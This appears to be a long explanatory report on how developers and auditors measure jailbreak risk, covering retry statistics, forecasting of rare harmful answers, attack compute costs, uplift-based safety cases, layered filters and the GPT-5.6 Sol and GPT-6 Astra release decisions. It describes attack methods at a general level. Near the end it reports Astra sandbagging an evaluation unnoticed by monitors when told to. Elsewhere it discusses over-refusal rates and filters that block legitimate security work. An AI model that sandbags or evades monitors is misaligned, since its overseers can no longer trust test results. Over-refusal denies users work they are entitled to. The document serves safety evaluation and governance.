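| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 looks only slightly safer than Llama-3.1-8B when each model answers each request once, but the difference is much larger after 10,000 answers per request. Olmo gave no harmful answers to 82% of the requests in that many tries. By the rule of three, its failure rate on each of those requests is probably below 0.03% per try, but it may not be zero.

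The high figures may be inflated, because an automated judge scored the answers and even very rare false alarms add up over 10,000 tries. Olmo's low figure implies that the judge raised few false alarms on Olmo's answers, but it may have raised more on another model's answers.

A request that never gets a harmful answer in one wording may get one in another. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request 25 times, without intending the rewordings as attacks, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. In the table of two bots, retrying worked on only 1% of requests because the attacker never changed the wording.

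Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computing, so Angell and colleagues also developed a shortcut. They alter a copy of the model to make it more willing to give harmful answers, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. If the copy is a hundred times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. With 500 answers, this method can estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary answers without a failure would only give an upper bound of 0.6%. The method requires access to the model's files, so a developer can use it on a commercial chatbot but most outside auditors cannot.

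### From 100 tries to 1,000

A tester who can make only 100 tries per request may still want to know what an attacker could do with 1,000. The obvious method, putting each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated tries, is unreliable for a request on which all 100 tries failed. The observed rate is then zero, so the formula predicts that no number of tries would succeed.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate how the success probabilities are spread over all the requests, including probabilities too small to show up in 100 tries. They assume that the spread follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have never yielded then shrinks in a regular way:

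share unbroken after N tries ≈ share unbroken after n tries × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from the same test and depends on how many requests have a success probability near zero. If 40% of requests have not succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 16% will still not have succeeded after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the method with three attacks, two models and two judges, using 159 harmful requests. They used results from 100 tries to predict the risk over 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points and a largest error of about 6. The obvious method had an average error of 12.04 points and never overestimated the risk.

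The ranking of attacks by success rate can change with the number of tries. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters in the prompt succeeded less often on the first try than a program trained to write attacks. By the fifteenth try it was ahead, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained program. A tester who measures only first tries could therefore warn a developer about the wrong attack.

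The formula is pessimistic because a Beta distribution implies that every request will eventually get past the bot's safeguards if it is tried enough times. It therefore cannot describe a bot that never fails on 99% of requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also disputes the formula's shape, finding that success over many tries does not follow a clean power law. Good evidence supports using the method to predict results for ten times as many tries as the tester made, but it would be a mistake to use it for a million.

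### Forecasting the worst question

Besides more tries at the same questions, a released chatbot receives many more questions than any test contains, and some may be far more dangerous than the worst one tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, presents a way to estimate how dangerous those questions could be.

One forecasting method measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the restricted behaviour when somebody sends that prompt once. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost always get a refusal in a test. The probability still shows how close the model came to failing, and the method uses it to forecast failures nobody has seen yet.

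Jones and colleagues take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They plot the scores against the logarithm of each score's rarity, fit a straight line, and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume it follows the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is straight, and give an intuition for this choice but no proof.

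On such a line, −log p shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the phone company's tester measures 1,000 customer questions. The worst question in a hundred has an elicitation probability of about 1 in 10,000, or 10^−4, and the worst in the whole thousand has a probability of 1 in 100, or 10^−2. The exponent has halved, so the method assumes that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in questions.

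| Number of questions | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 32% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 56% | Forecast |

The worst question in the test would make the chatbot reveal the price once in a hundred tries, so the tester might well see no failures. The forecast is that at least one in a million questions will make the chatbot reveal it in more than half of tries.

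To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then compared forecasts from small samples with the results from large ones. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, which implies that the forecasts outside the factor-of-ten range missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The errors still averaged less than two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny.

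The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and those are the dangerous errors. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten worst, were too low 72% of the time.

Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but is a poor measure of whether it would give useful instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key ingredient or technique. They were most interested in cases where no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later prompt did. The forecast predicted 75% of these cases, so a developer relying on it would have missed the rest.

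### When the forecast fails

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. For accidents in ordinary use, a developer can come close to meeting these assumptions by testing on a sample of last month's conversations. The assumptions are much weaker for jailbreaks, because the next technique may not resemble anything in the sample.

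*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) independently tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight beyond the tested range and that the test includes the most dangerous kinds of prompt. In another of their experiments, only 0.32% of prompts were of an especially effective kind. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a simulated deployment with 891 usually contained at least one. The ten worst test prompts were then all ordinary, and a line through them could not predict the results of the especially effective ones. Developers facing a new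 jailbreak are usually in the same position, with no examples of it in their tests.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But the training needs examples of the dangerous kind, so it does not solve the problem of techniques nobody has seen. The model could also learn to score well without becoming safer. They checked for this by sampling longer replies and found no leaks.

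Two other papers from 2026 improve the measurements that go into a forecast. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* focuses on the probabilities of individual rare events, which could make forecasts more precise. Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentences with their estimates for whole answers, and predicted the worst cases among unseen prompts well. But they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so most of the "unseen" prompts were new wordings of requests the test already contained. Holding back whole subjects would have been a harder check.

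### Measuring cost instead of counting tries

A success rate after ten tries doesn't account for how much computation each try takes. One attack may send a ready-made prompt, while another runs the model more than a hundred times to choose each new version of the prompt. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore count the arithmetic operations an attack uses. Writing an answer takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 2.4 trillion operations for a 300-token answer. They add the operations used by any other models the attack needs, then plot the attack's success rate against the total.

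Two numbers summarise each curve. The first is the computation needed to break half of the requests. The second, average efficiency, is the risk the attacker gains per unit of computation. This measure is still informative when an attack never reaches half. On one version of the model Tulu 3, two of the attacks never reached half, but one was seven times as efficient as the other.

Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable model, before and after extra safety training, and their results show why the choice of attack matters. The computation figures are in trillions of operations per request, and the percentages are the share of requests for which the attack succeeded within ten tries.

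| Attack | Computation to break half, before | Broken, before | Computation to break half, after | Broken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 21.2 | 86% | 24.5 | 83% |
| Rewording by another model | 31.3 | 98% | 44.8 | 75% |
| Search using the model's internal gradients | Not reached | 36% | 189.0 | 67% |

The two simpler attacks broke the original model easily, and safety training made both take more effort. A tester who ran only the gradient search, the most elaborate of the three, would conclude instead that the original model was fairly robust and that safety training had weakened it. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training prompts, which were in natural language, while the gradient search produces strings unlike anything a person would write.

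The computation needed to break half the requests also varied by subject. After the safety training, harassment, the best protected, took about five times as much as cybercrime. Later training can lower the amount again. On Tulu 3, the computation that templates needed fell by half, from 52.4 to 25.7 trillion operations, over two further stages of training. A developer that measures it before the final stage may therefore publish a figure twice as high as it should be.

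The absolute amounts of computing time are tiny. A run of 200 requests with either of the two faster attacks took about half an hour to an hour on a single graphics chip, or less than twenty seconds per request. The comparisons are more useful than the totals, but they come from tests on models with at most 8 billion parameters, with ten tries per request, an automated judge and no attacks designed around a particular defence.

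The amount of computation used is a fair way to compare automated attacks because it does not depend on prices, but it leaves out the expert's time, the accounts that a company closes and the risk of getting caught. The cost in dollars is easier for a buyer to understand, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that it varied more than a hundredfold between models. However, that cost can drop suddenly if somebody publishes a better way of searching for attacks.

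### A search that finds nothing

If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the resulting 0.3% upper bound on the success rate applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same components. It does not cover attacks that an expert or a different program would put together.

The rule of three also gives a lower bound on cost. If n tries all fail and each costs c, the success rate is probably below 3/n, so the average cost of a success is probably above c × n/3, or a third of what the tester spent. A developer that spends $15,000 on a search and finds nothing can claim that a success by the same method costs at least $5,000 on average. To claim at least $1 million, it would have to spend $3 million and still find nothing.

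Failed attempts can put an upper limit on the success rate only if the attempts are independent. Steps in a program that keeps improving one prompt are not, because the program may get stuck early and use its remaining steps on variations of a bad idea. Ten separate runs of 100 steps each therefore count as ten trials, not 1,000. If all ten fail, the success rate per run could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

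Plenty of evidence shows that failed searches for jailbreaks can mislead. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues on twelve defences whose inventors had reported failure rates near zero. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time. The inventors' numbers may have been accurate for the attacks they ran.

A search that finds no jailbreaks is more informative if the tester has first shown that it can find a known weakness. The phone company's tester could alter a copy of the bot so that one unusual phrasing makes it give the rival's price, then run the search on the copy. If the search misses this planted weakness, finding nothing in the real bot is very weak evidence that the bot has no such weakness. Running several unrelated kinds of search also helps, because they are less likely to miss the same weaknesses.

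Jones and colleagues note that a program optimising its prompts can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice. Finding one refutes a claim that nobody can get a prohibited answer, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary customers will get one.

### Matching the sentence to the result

All bounds in this table are at 95% confidence.

| Result obtained | Sentence it supports | Sentence it does not support |
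|---|---|---|
| No failures in 3,000 randomly chosen customer conversations | "At most 0.1% of conversations like these contain a failure." | "Attackers will fail 99.9% of the time." |
| 0.1% of tries fail, with each request asked once | "On average, one try in a thousand fails on this set of requests." | "Any request will probably give way after 1,000 tries." |
| One prompt gets 10,000 refusals in 10,000 tries | "This exact prompt works on fewer than 0.03% of tries." | "The chatbot will not answer this question." |
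| An attack breaks 60% of requests within 100 tries each | "This attack will break at least 60% of similar requests if it has 1,000 tries." | "The other 40% are safe." |
| A forecast from 1,000 prompts gives the worst of 100,000 a 32% chance of success | "If later prompts resemble the test, expect at least one that often works." | "No prompt will work much more than 32% of the time." |
| Templates need 24.5 trillion operations to break half the requests | "This attack needs about that much computation on this model." | "Breaking this model takes at least that much computation." |
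| None of 1,000 random attacks works | "Fewer than 0.3% of the attacks that this search produces work." | "Fewer than 0.3% of all attacks work." |
| A search costing $15,000 finds nothing | "A success by this method costs at least $5,000 on average." | "An attacker needs at least $5,000." |

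## Deciding whether to release

A developer deciding whether to release a chatbot has to know how long an attacker needs to get past its safeguards, but also how many people would try, how long they would keep trying and how much damage a success would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines these into a single estimate of the harm that a release would add, which the developer compares with a limit.

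Their imagined developer has a chatbot that, without safeguards, could meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm, so the developer cannot make an inability claim. The developer claims instead that, with safeguards on, the chatbot adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm per year, measured in deaths or money. The developer should set this limit before testing, because otherwise it could raise the limit until the chatbot passed.

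The attackers in this safety case are novices, defined here as people with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt means more than two weeks of work. The risk from trained weapons scientists and state programmes would need a separate argument.

### Measuring the attacker's lost time

Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of the attacker's project. A red team then tries to get the chatbot to fulfil them. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for how helpful it is compared with the answer the model gives without safeguards. A curve for each red-teamer shows how the number of requests fulfilled changes with the hours spent evading the safeguards. The developer combines these curves and extends them to longer periods.

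Account bans are easier to test separately, since a red-teamer without an account cannot look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have lost their account and adds hours to their score. A second team determines how many hours to add by timing how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The team cannot use illegal methods, so experts estimate how much faster those would be.

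Clymer and colleagues want the whole procedure to err towards overstating the risk. The red-teamers are better at evading safeguards than novices, and they can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs the answers in a certain order. They earn a bonus for succeeding and own no shares in the developer, because a shareholder might profit from the release and so try less hard.

### The uplift model

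To turn hours into harm, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model:

added risk = risk with the safeguarded chatbot − risk without the chatbot

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage per success. p(t) is the chance of success after working for time t, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to work. The integral is therefore the average chance of success over all attempts.

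Experts estimate p(t) for novices without the chatbot and for novices who have it with no safeguards. The red team's results then give the curve for the safeguarded chatbot. A novice asks the same questions in the same order, but each stage takes longer because of the time lost to evasion:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A novice makes r requests at Q per day and spends a total time E(r) evading the safeguards. If 20 days of work with an unprotected chatbot would give a certain chance of success, and evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance.

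The following numbers are invented. Suppose novices make 50 attempts a year, each lasting 60 eight-hour working days, and a success does $1 billion of damage. Without the chatbot, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. With the unprotected chatbot, the chance rises by 0.01 percentage points with each day of work, reaching 0.6% after 60 days. A novice makes four requests per day of work. The developer's limit is $30 million of added harm a year.

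Without the chatbot, the expected harm is 50 × $1 billion × 0.1%, or $50 million a year. Releasing the chatbot without safeguards would raise this to $300 million a year, adding $250 million. The safeguards reduce the added harm as follows.

| Hours of evasion per request | Days left for the project, out of 60 | Chance of success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.60% | $250 million |
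| 1 | 40 | 0.40% | $150 million |
| 2 | 30 | 0.30% | $100 million |
| 4 | 20 | 0.20% | $50 million |
| 6 | 15 | 0.15% | $25 million |
| 8 | 12 | 0.12% | $10 million |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10% | None |

The developer can release the chatbot if jailbreaking it takes six hours per request, but not if it takes four. If it takes more than ten hours, a novice would do better without the chatbot.

These hours apply to every request. With a universal jailbreak, the novice spends the six hours once and has more than 59 days left, so the added harm is about $246 million, almost as much as with no safeguards. If the developer closes each jailbreak within a day, the novice needs a new one for every day of work, and the added harm falls to about $121 million. A headline that a universal jailbreak took six hours therefore leaves out how long the jailbreak kept working, which matters more.

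The answer is just as sensitive to inputs unrelated to the chatbot. With 100 attempts a year instead of 50, the added harm at six hours per request doubles to $50 million and exceeds the limit. Nobody has good statistics on how many people would spend two weeks or more on such a project, so two honest teams' estimates could easily differ by a factor of two. A developer should publish its inputs and show the result for pessimistic values as well as likely ones.

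Clymer and colleagues concede that some of the model's assumptions are false, but maintain that a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts is the same with or without the chatbot. A chatbot might well encourage people who would not otherwise have tried, so the developer has to allow for them by assuming a high number of attempts.

### Measuring again after release

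The estimate can quickly become outdated once the public starts looking for jailbreaks. The imagined developer therefore keeps its red team working after release, with access to the same websites and black markets as an attacker. It also pays for reported jailbreaks, and buys one on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay. If the estimate is heading for the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

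Clymer and colleagues check whether responding within a month is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. The risk rises quickly, then levels off. In their example it takes three months to exceed the limit, so a developer that responds within one month stays below it. They call the one-month period arbitrary, and the three months depend on the example's inputs.

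The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak attracts no more attackers, which seems optimistic. A bigger problem is that some harms take much less than three months. Someone with a working exploit can attack a company the same day, and Clymer and colleagues leave these faster harms as an open question. The method is therefore better suited to assessing the risk from slow laboratory projects than from cyber attacks, although cyber attacks were a main concern when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

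### How layers combine

Developers usually rely on several safeguards at once. If each of two filters misses 10% of harmful requests and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1%. But if half of the harmful requests that pass the first filter also pass the second, 5% get through. For example, if the phone company's word list and classifier both looked for the rival's name, a customer who used the rival's nickname would get past both.

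OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 show how large this effect can be. The company's monitoring system checks both prompts and answers, and OpenAI reports how many high-risk cases from a deliberately difficult set each check catches. In the table, we assume that the overall figure counts a case as caught if either check flags it.

| | Prompt check misses | Answer check misses | Both would miss, if unrelated | Both miss, as reported |
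|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cyber | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

For cyber, adding the prompt check to the answer check reduces the miss rate by less than one percentage point, as expected, since the same monitoring models carry out both checks. A different kind of safeguard should help more. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. Separate training does not help with a dangerous topic that OpenAI's policy leaves out, because both safeguards follow that policy.

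The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test safeguards individually and together. Individual tests make it easier to find the weak one, while combined tests can reveal problems that appear only when the safeguards run together. The release decision should be based on the combined result, not on the product of the individual miss rates.

Layers can also protect against a project with many steps. OpenAI argues that if an attacker needs a new jailbreak for every exchange, the effort required grows exponentially with the number of exchanges. This is true only if a failure sends the attacker back to the start. If an attack takes 100 exchanges and each has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance of completing all 100 without a failure is about one in 38,000. But an attacker who can retry after a refusal needs only about 111 tries on average. If a few refusals lead to a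 ban, and a new account means starting again, the effort required is much closer to OpenAI's description. Closing accounts promptly may therefore protect more than a slightly better filter would.

### Harmless requests that the filters block

A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% blocks a million out of 100 million harmless requests. If there are also 1,000 harmful requests and the filter catches 950, fewer than one in a thousand blocked requests is harmful. Each further layer adds its own mistakes, so two such filters with unrelated errors block almost two million harmless requests.

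Developers can miss fewer attacks if they accept flagging more harmless requests. Anthropic does this with the safety margin in its cyber classifiers, which let a request pass only if it looks clearly safe. It made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic says a classifier it added in June 2026 blocks one reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It did not say how many more.

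Security professionals have the most reason to complain, because finding vulnerabilities is part of their ordinary work and Anthropic's classifiers block requests to do it. A defender whose network is under attack does not have time to look for a way around the filter, while an attacker can spend a week on it. OpenAI also accepts that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt tasks that seem unrelated to security, particularly long ones.

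Developers can reduce the burden on legitimate users. Anthropic passes blocked requests to a less capable model, and OpenAI offers users the same option, so a programmer with a simple question may still get a good answer. Both companies also place fewer restrictions on vetted defenders. This helps an established security firm more than a volunteer who maintains free software and has no employer to vouch for her.

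A developer can also make the model refuse less and rely on the filters behind it. In OpenAI's biology tests, run without the filters, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5, but gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most serious requests, up from 4.2%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also found that Sol occasionally gave potentially hazardous information without its filters. The change makes sense if the filters catch most of the additional unsafe answers, but it makes the release more dependent on the filters.

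Better training can sometimes reduce both unsafe answers and false positives. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. This is the developer's claim about its own tests, but it is a reason not to accept every false positive as necessary for safety.

### When other tools give the same help

A jailbreak may do little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. When researchers reported a technique for jailbreaking Fable 5, Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models, and several found the same software flaws. The researchers' report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not brought out any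 ability unique to its strongest models. It has since proposed that developers score jailbreaks partly on "capability gain", which is how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools.

The comparison with weaker models is relevant because blocking something that is freely available elsewhere burdens harmless users and stops few attackers. But it has to cover everything the jailbreak makes possible. Weaker models can find the flaws in one report, but they might not find the harder flaws that the same technique might get Fable 5 to find. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, when it had a strong interest in the result.

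A worse problem with using the comparison to decide on releases is that it can leave harm out of every developer's safety case. In the invented example, an unprotected chatbot adds $250 million of harm a year. Suppose two companies each have such a chatbot, and either one gives attackers all the help they can use. Each company can truthfully say that its own release adds no harm, because the other chatbot is already available. The $250 million of harm still happens, but neither safety case includes it. Every developer can also compare its chatbot with the least protected one on the market, so the standard falls whenever somebody releases one with less protection.

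Clymer and colleagues' formula allows this, since the risk "without the chatbot" means without this particular chatbot. A developer can avoid the problem by comparing its product with the tools available in a fixed year, as OpenAI does with 2021 in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Today's tools are still the right comparison for deciding which of several reported jailbreaks to repair first, but a poor one for deciding how much protection a new model needs.

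### From general release to withholding

If the estimated harm is too high, the developer has several options short of abandoning the model.

| Option | Main advantage | Main cost | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release with safeguards | Everybody can use the model, including defenders | Anyone can look for jailbreaks | Yes, it can restrict access later |
| Release of the model's files | Anyone can study and adapt the model | Anyone can remove the safeguards | No |
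| Tiered access | The riskiest functions go only to vetted users | Honest people who fail the vetting lose out | Yes, account by account |
| Delay | The developer can improve the safeguards first | Everybody waits, and a rival may release first | Yes |
| Withholding | Outsiders cannot misuse the model | Nobody outside benefits | Yes |

Releasing the files differs from releasing a hosted chatbot because the developer cannot correct the product once other people have copies. Clymer and colleagues' safety case depends on being able to correct it within a month, so a developer that wants to release the files has to argue instead that the model lacks dangerous abilities or that society can cope with them. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives two such alternatives: showing that the risk is acceptable without any safeguards, and building up defences outside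 the company, for instance by protecting critical infrastructure against cyber attacks. In the uplift model, stronger defences reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage each success causes, whichever chatbot the attacker uses.

Withholding a model does not remove every risk either. OpenAI points out that a model with strong cyber skills could do harm inside the company by taking unauthorised actions. In August 2026, before any customer had access to Astra, OpenAI therefore paused internal work on the model that did not meet its stricter security controls.

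A developer can also combine these options by starting with a small group of users, watching what happens and then opening the model to more people. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, explaining that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made two difficult release decisions within two months. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's own risk rules, has two relevant levels of cyber ability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

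| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| General release | July 2026, after a limited preview | September 2026, after delays to training and release |
| OpenAI's cyber rating | High | Critical |
| Cyber ability in OpenAI's tests | Found flaws and parts of exploits, but completed no attack on a well-protected target without human help | Turned unknown flaws into working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system |
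| Resistance to jailbreaks | AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round | Refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol |
| Most advanced cyber functions | Vetted users | A small group of testers at first, more defenders later |

OpenAI released Sol knowing that AISI had got past its cyber safeguards in every round and expected to find similar jailbreaks again. Its public case for release therefore depends heavily on what a jailbroken Sol could not do. OpenAI judged that groups planning the worst attacks, such as one on industrial control systems, would still lack the skill and resources they needed. It also argued that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them, so wide access would help defenders, though they might lose this advantage as models improved.

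This argument is reasonable for catastrophes, but it leaves out harm to smaller victims. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Sol completed all 32 steps in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small companies with weak security once it was inside the network and instructed to attack. The simulation was simpler than a real network and had no active defenders. Still, OpenAI in effect accepted some risk to small companies in return for helping defenders in general, and it did not publish an estimate of the risk or the benefit.

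OpenAI also reported that Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as those of earlier models. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the blocked requests were harmless.

OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra, if jailbroken, would fail at the most serious attacks. It responded by delaying parts of Astra's development and release, training the model to refuse more reliably, and restricting access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced functions. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* says the general version helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code but blocks the creation of exploits. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

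Tiered access is only as strong as the refusals and filters that enforce it. The public and the testers use the same model with different safeguards, so a good enough jailbreak of the public version could give an attacker the restricted functions. Astra's higher refusal rate is encouraging, but neither of OpenAI's two announcements includes an estimate of how many hours an attacker would need, which the uplift model requires.

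OpenAI also disclosed that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol could. When testers told it to deliberately do badly in an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors noticing. Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes the claim that the model behaves in tests as it will after release. Part of their evidence, from 2025, is that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Astra's results make that harder to assume. However, OpenAI obtained these results mostly by telling Astra to evade the monitors, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol.

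In both cases OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it has not published a numerical limit for that risk. For Sol, an internal group of safety advisers saw a fuller report, which OpenAI kept private partly because it could help attackers. Outsiders can see that OpenAI rightly restricted the more dangerous model more tightly, but they cannot check whether either model's risk was below a limit set beforehand.

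### Objections to safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers write safety cases too late. They point out that engineers in other industries start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. They would want an AI developer to consider, for example, whether to change the training data so that the model never learns how to make certain weapons. They criticize work from 2024 onwards in general, and Clymer and colleagues' example partly answers them because testing continues for as long as the chatbot is available. But the example starts with a finished model that already has the dangerous ability. The safety argument might be much easier to make if the developer had removed that ability earlier.

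Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data is difficult, as the Frontier Model Forum explains. Much of the text that teaches a model about dangerous viruses also helps it assist with vaccine research, and a model may work out dangerous knowledge from harmless sources. Developers therefore have good reason not to rely on data filtering alone, but they should still record which sources they left out and why.

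Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They discuss a related criticism by the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both sides object to a document that a developer writes to justify a launch.

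Safety cases can also be weak in how they connect evidence to claims. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published safety case template for supporting a major claim with evidence but not explaining why that evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues' outline has a similar gap, because several important claims rest on little more than "expert assessment". One of these claims is that the chatbot could push the risk above the limit only by helping novices along a single route to harm. A developer could not simply assume this, because OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 also includes experts who get help with known biological threats.

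Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Without a model, the people who decide on a release still have to guess how many attackers there are and how persistent they will be, and nobody else can see those guesses. But a precise result, such as $25 million, may look more trustworthy than the guesses behind it. Choosing pessimistic values throughout would protect against surprises, but Clymer and colleagues worry that overly cautious estimates would "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

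A developer can reduce the risk of paper safety by committing to a decision rule before testing. In the invented example, it would announce that it will not release the chatbot if the estimated added harm exceeds $30 million a year with either 50 or 100 attempts. At six hours of evasion per request, the estimate for 100 attempts is $50 million, so the developer would have to delay the launch or restrict access.

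## What auditors and laws can require

Outsiders can check such a decision rule only if someone independent of the developer sees the evidence. For example, an auditor who had promised secrecy could read the report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI kept private and publish a conclusion about it without the dangerous details. Brundage and colleagues propose this arrangement for the leading AI companies, and financial auditors have long worked this way.

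Laws can make some of this work compulsory. The European, Californian and New York laws on the most capable models require tests, written rules and reports, rather than a chatbot that nobody can jailbreak. Requiring that would not be sensible, because no developer of a general-purpose chatbot could comply.

### The auditor's work in order

Before anyone sends a prompt, the auditor and developer agree in writing on the claim to be tested, specifying the product, the version, the attacker and the result that would count as failure. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering this plan in advance, as many scientists do, so that nobody can choose the measure after seeing the results. The auditor also needs a list of everything else that runs on the same model. Otherwise the developer can submit its best-defended product, and an accurate report on that product will make the whole company look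 safe.

Next the auditor obtains access. If the developer refuses to show something without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as is established practice in financial auditing. The audit report should at least list what the developer refused to show.

The auditor then repeats a sample of the developer's own tests. Suppose the developer reports that its filters caught 96% of 1,000 high-risk conversations. The auditor reruns 200 of them, chosen at random. If the filters catch 189, or 94.5%, chance easily explains the difference. If they catch 160, either the developer's figure is wrong or the system has changed since. The auditor must also confirm that the version under test is the one customers use, for example by sending the same prompts through an ordinary account and comparing the answers.

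The next requirement is tests that the developer has not seen and so could not train the model to pass. These tests are hard to keep secret when the developer hosts the chatbot, because every prompt passes through the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to read, keep or train on an auditor's prompts without consent. Auditors can also plant distinctive strings of text in their test sets. If a later model recognises the strings, it was probably trained on the questions.

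To check monitoring and response, an auditor can run surprise drills with an unreported jailbreak and interview staff. Interviews can reveal gaps between written procedure and practice. For example, a company may require an engineer to review each alert within an hour, but the engineer may tell the auditor that nobody reads alerts at weekends.

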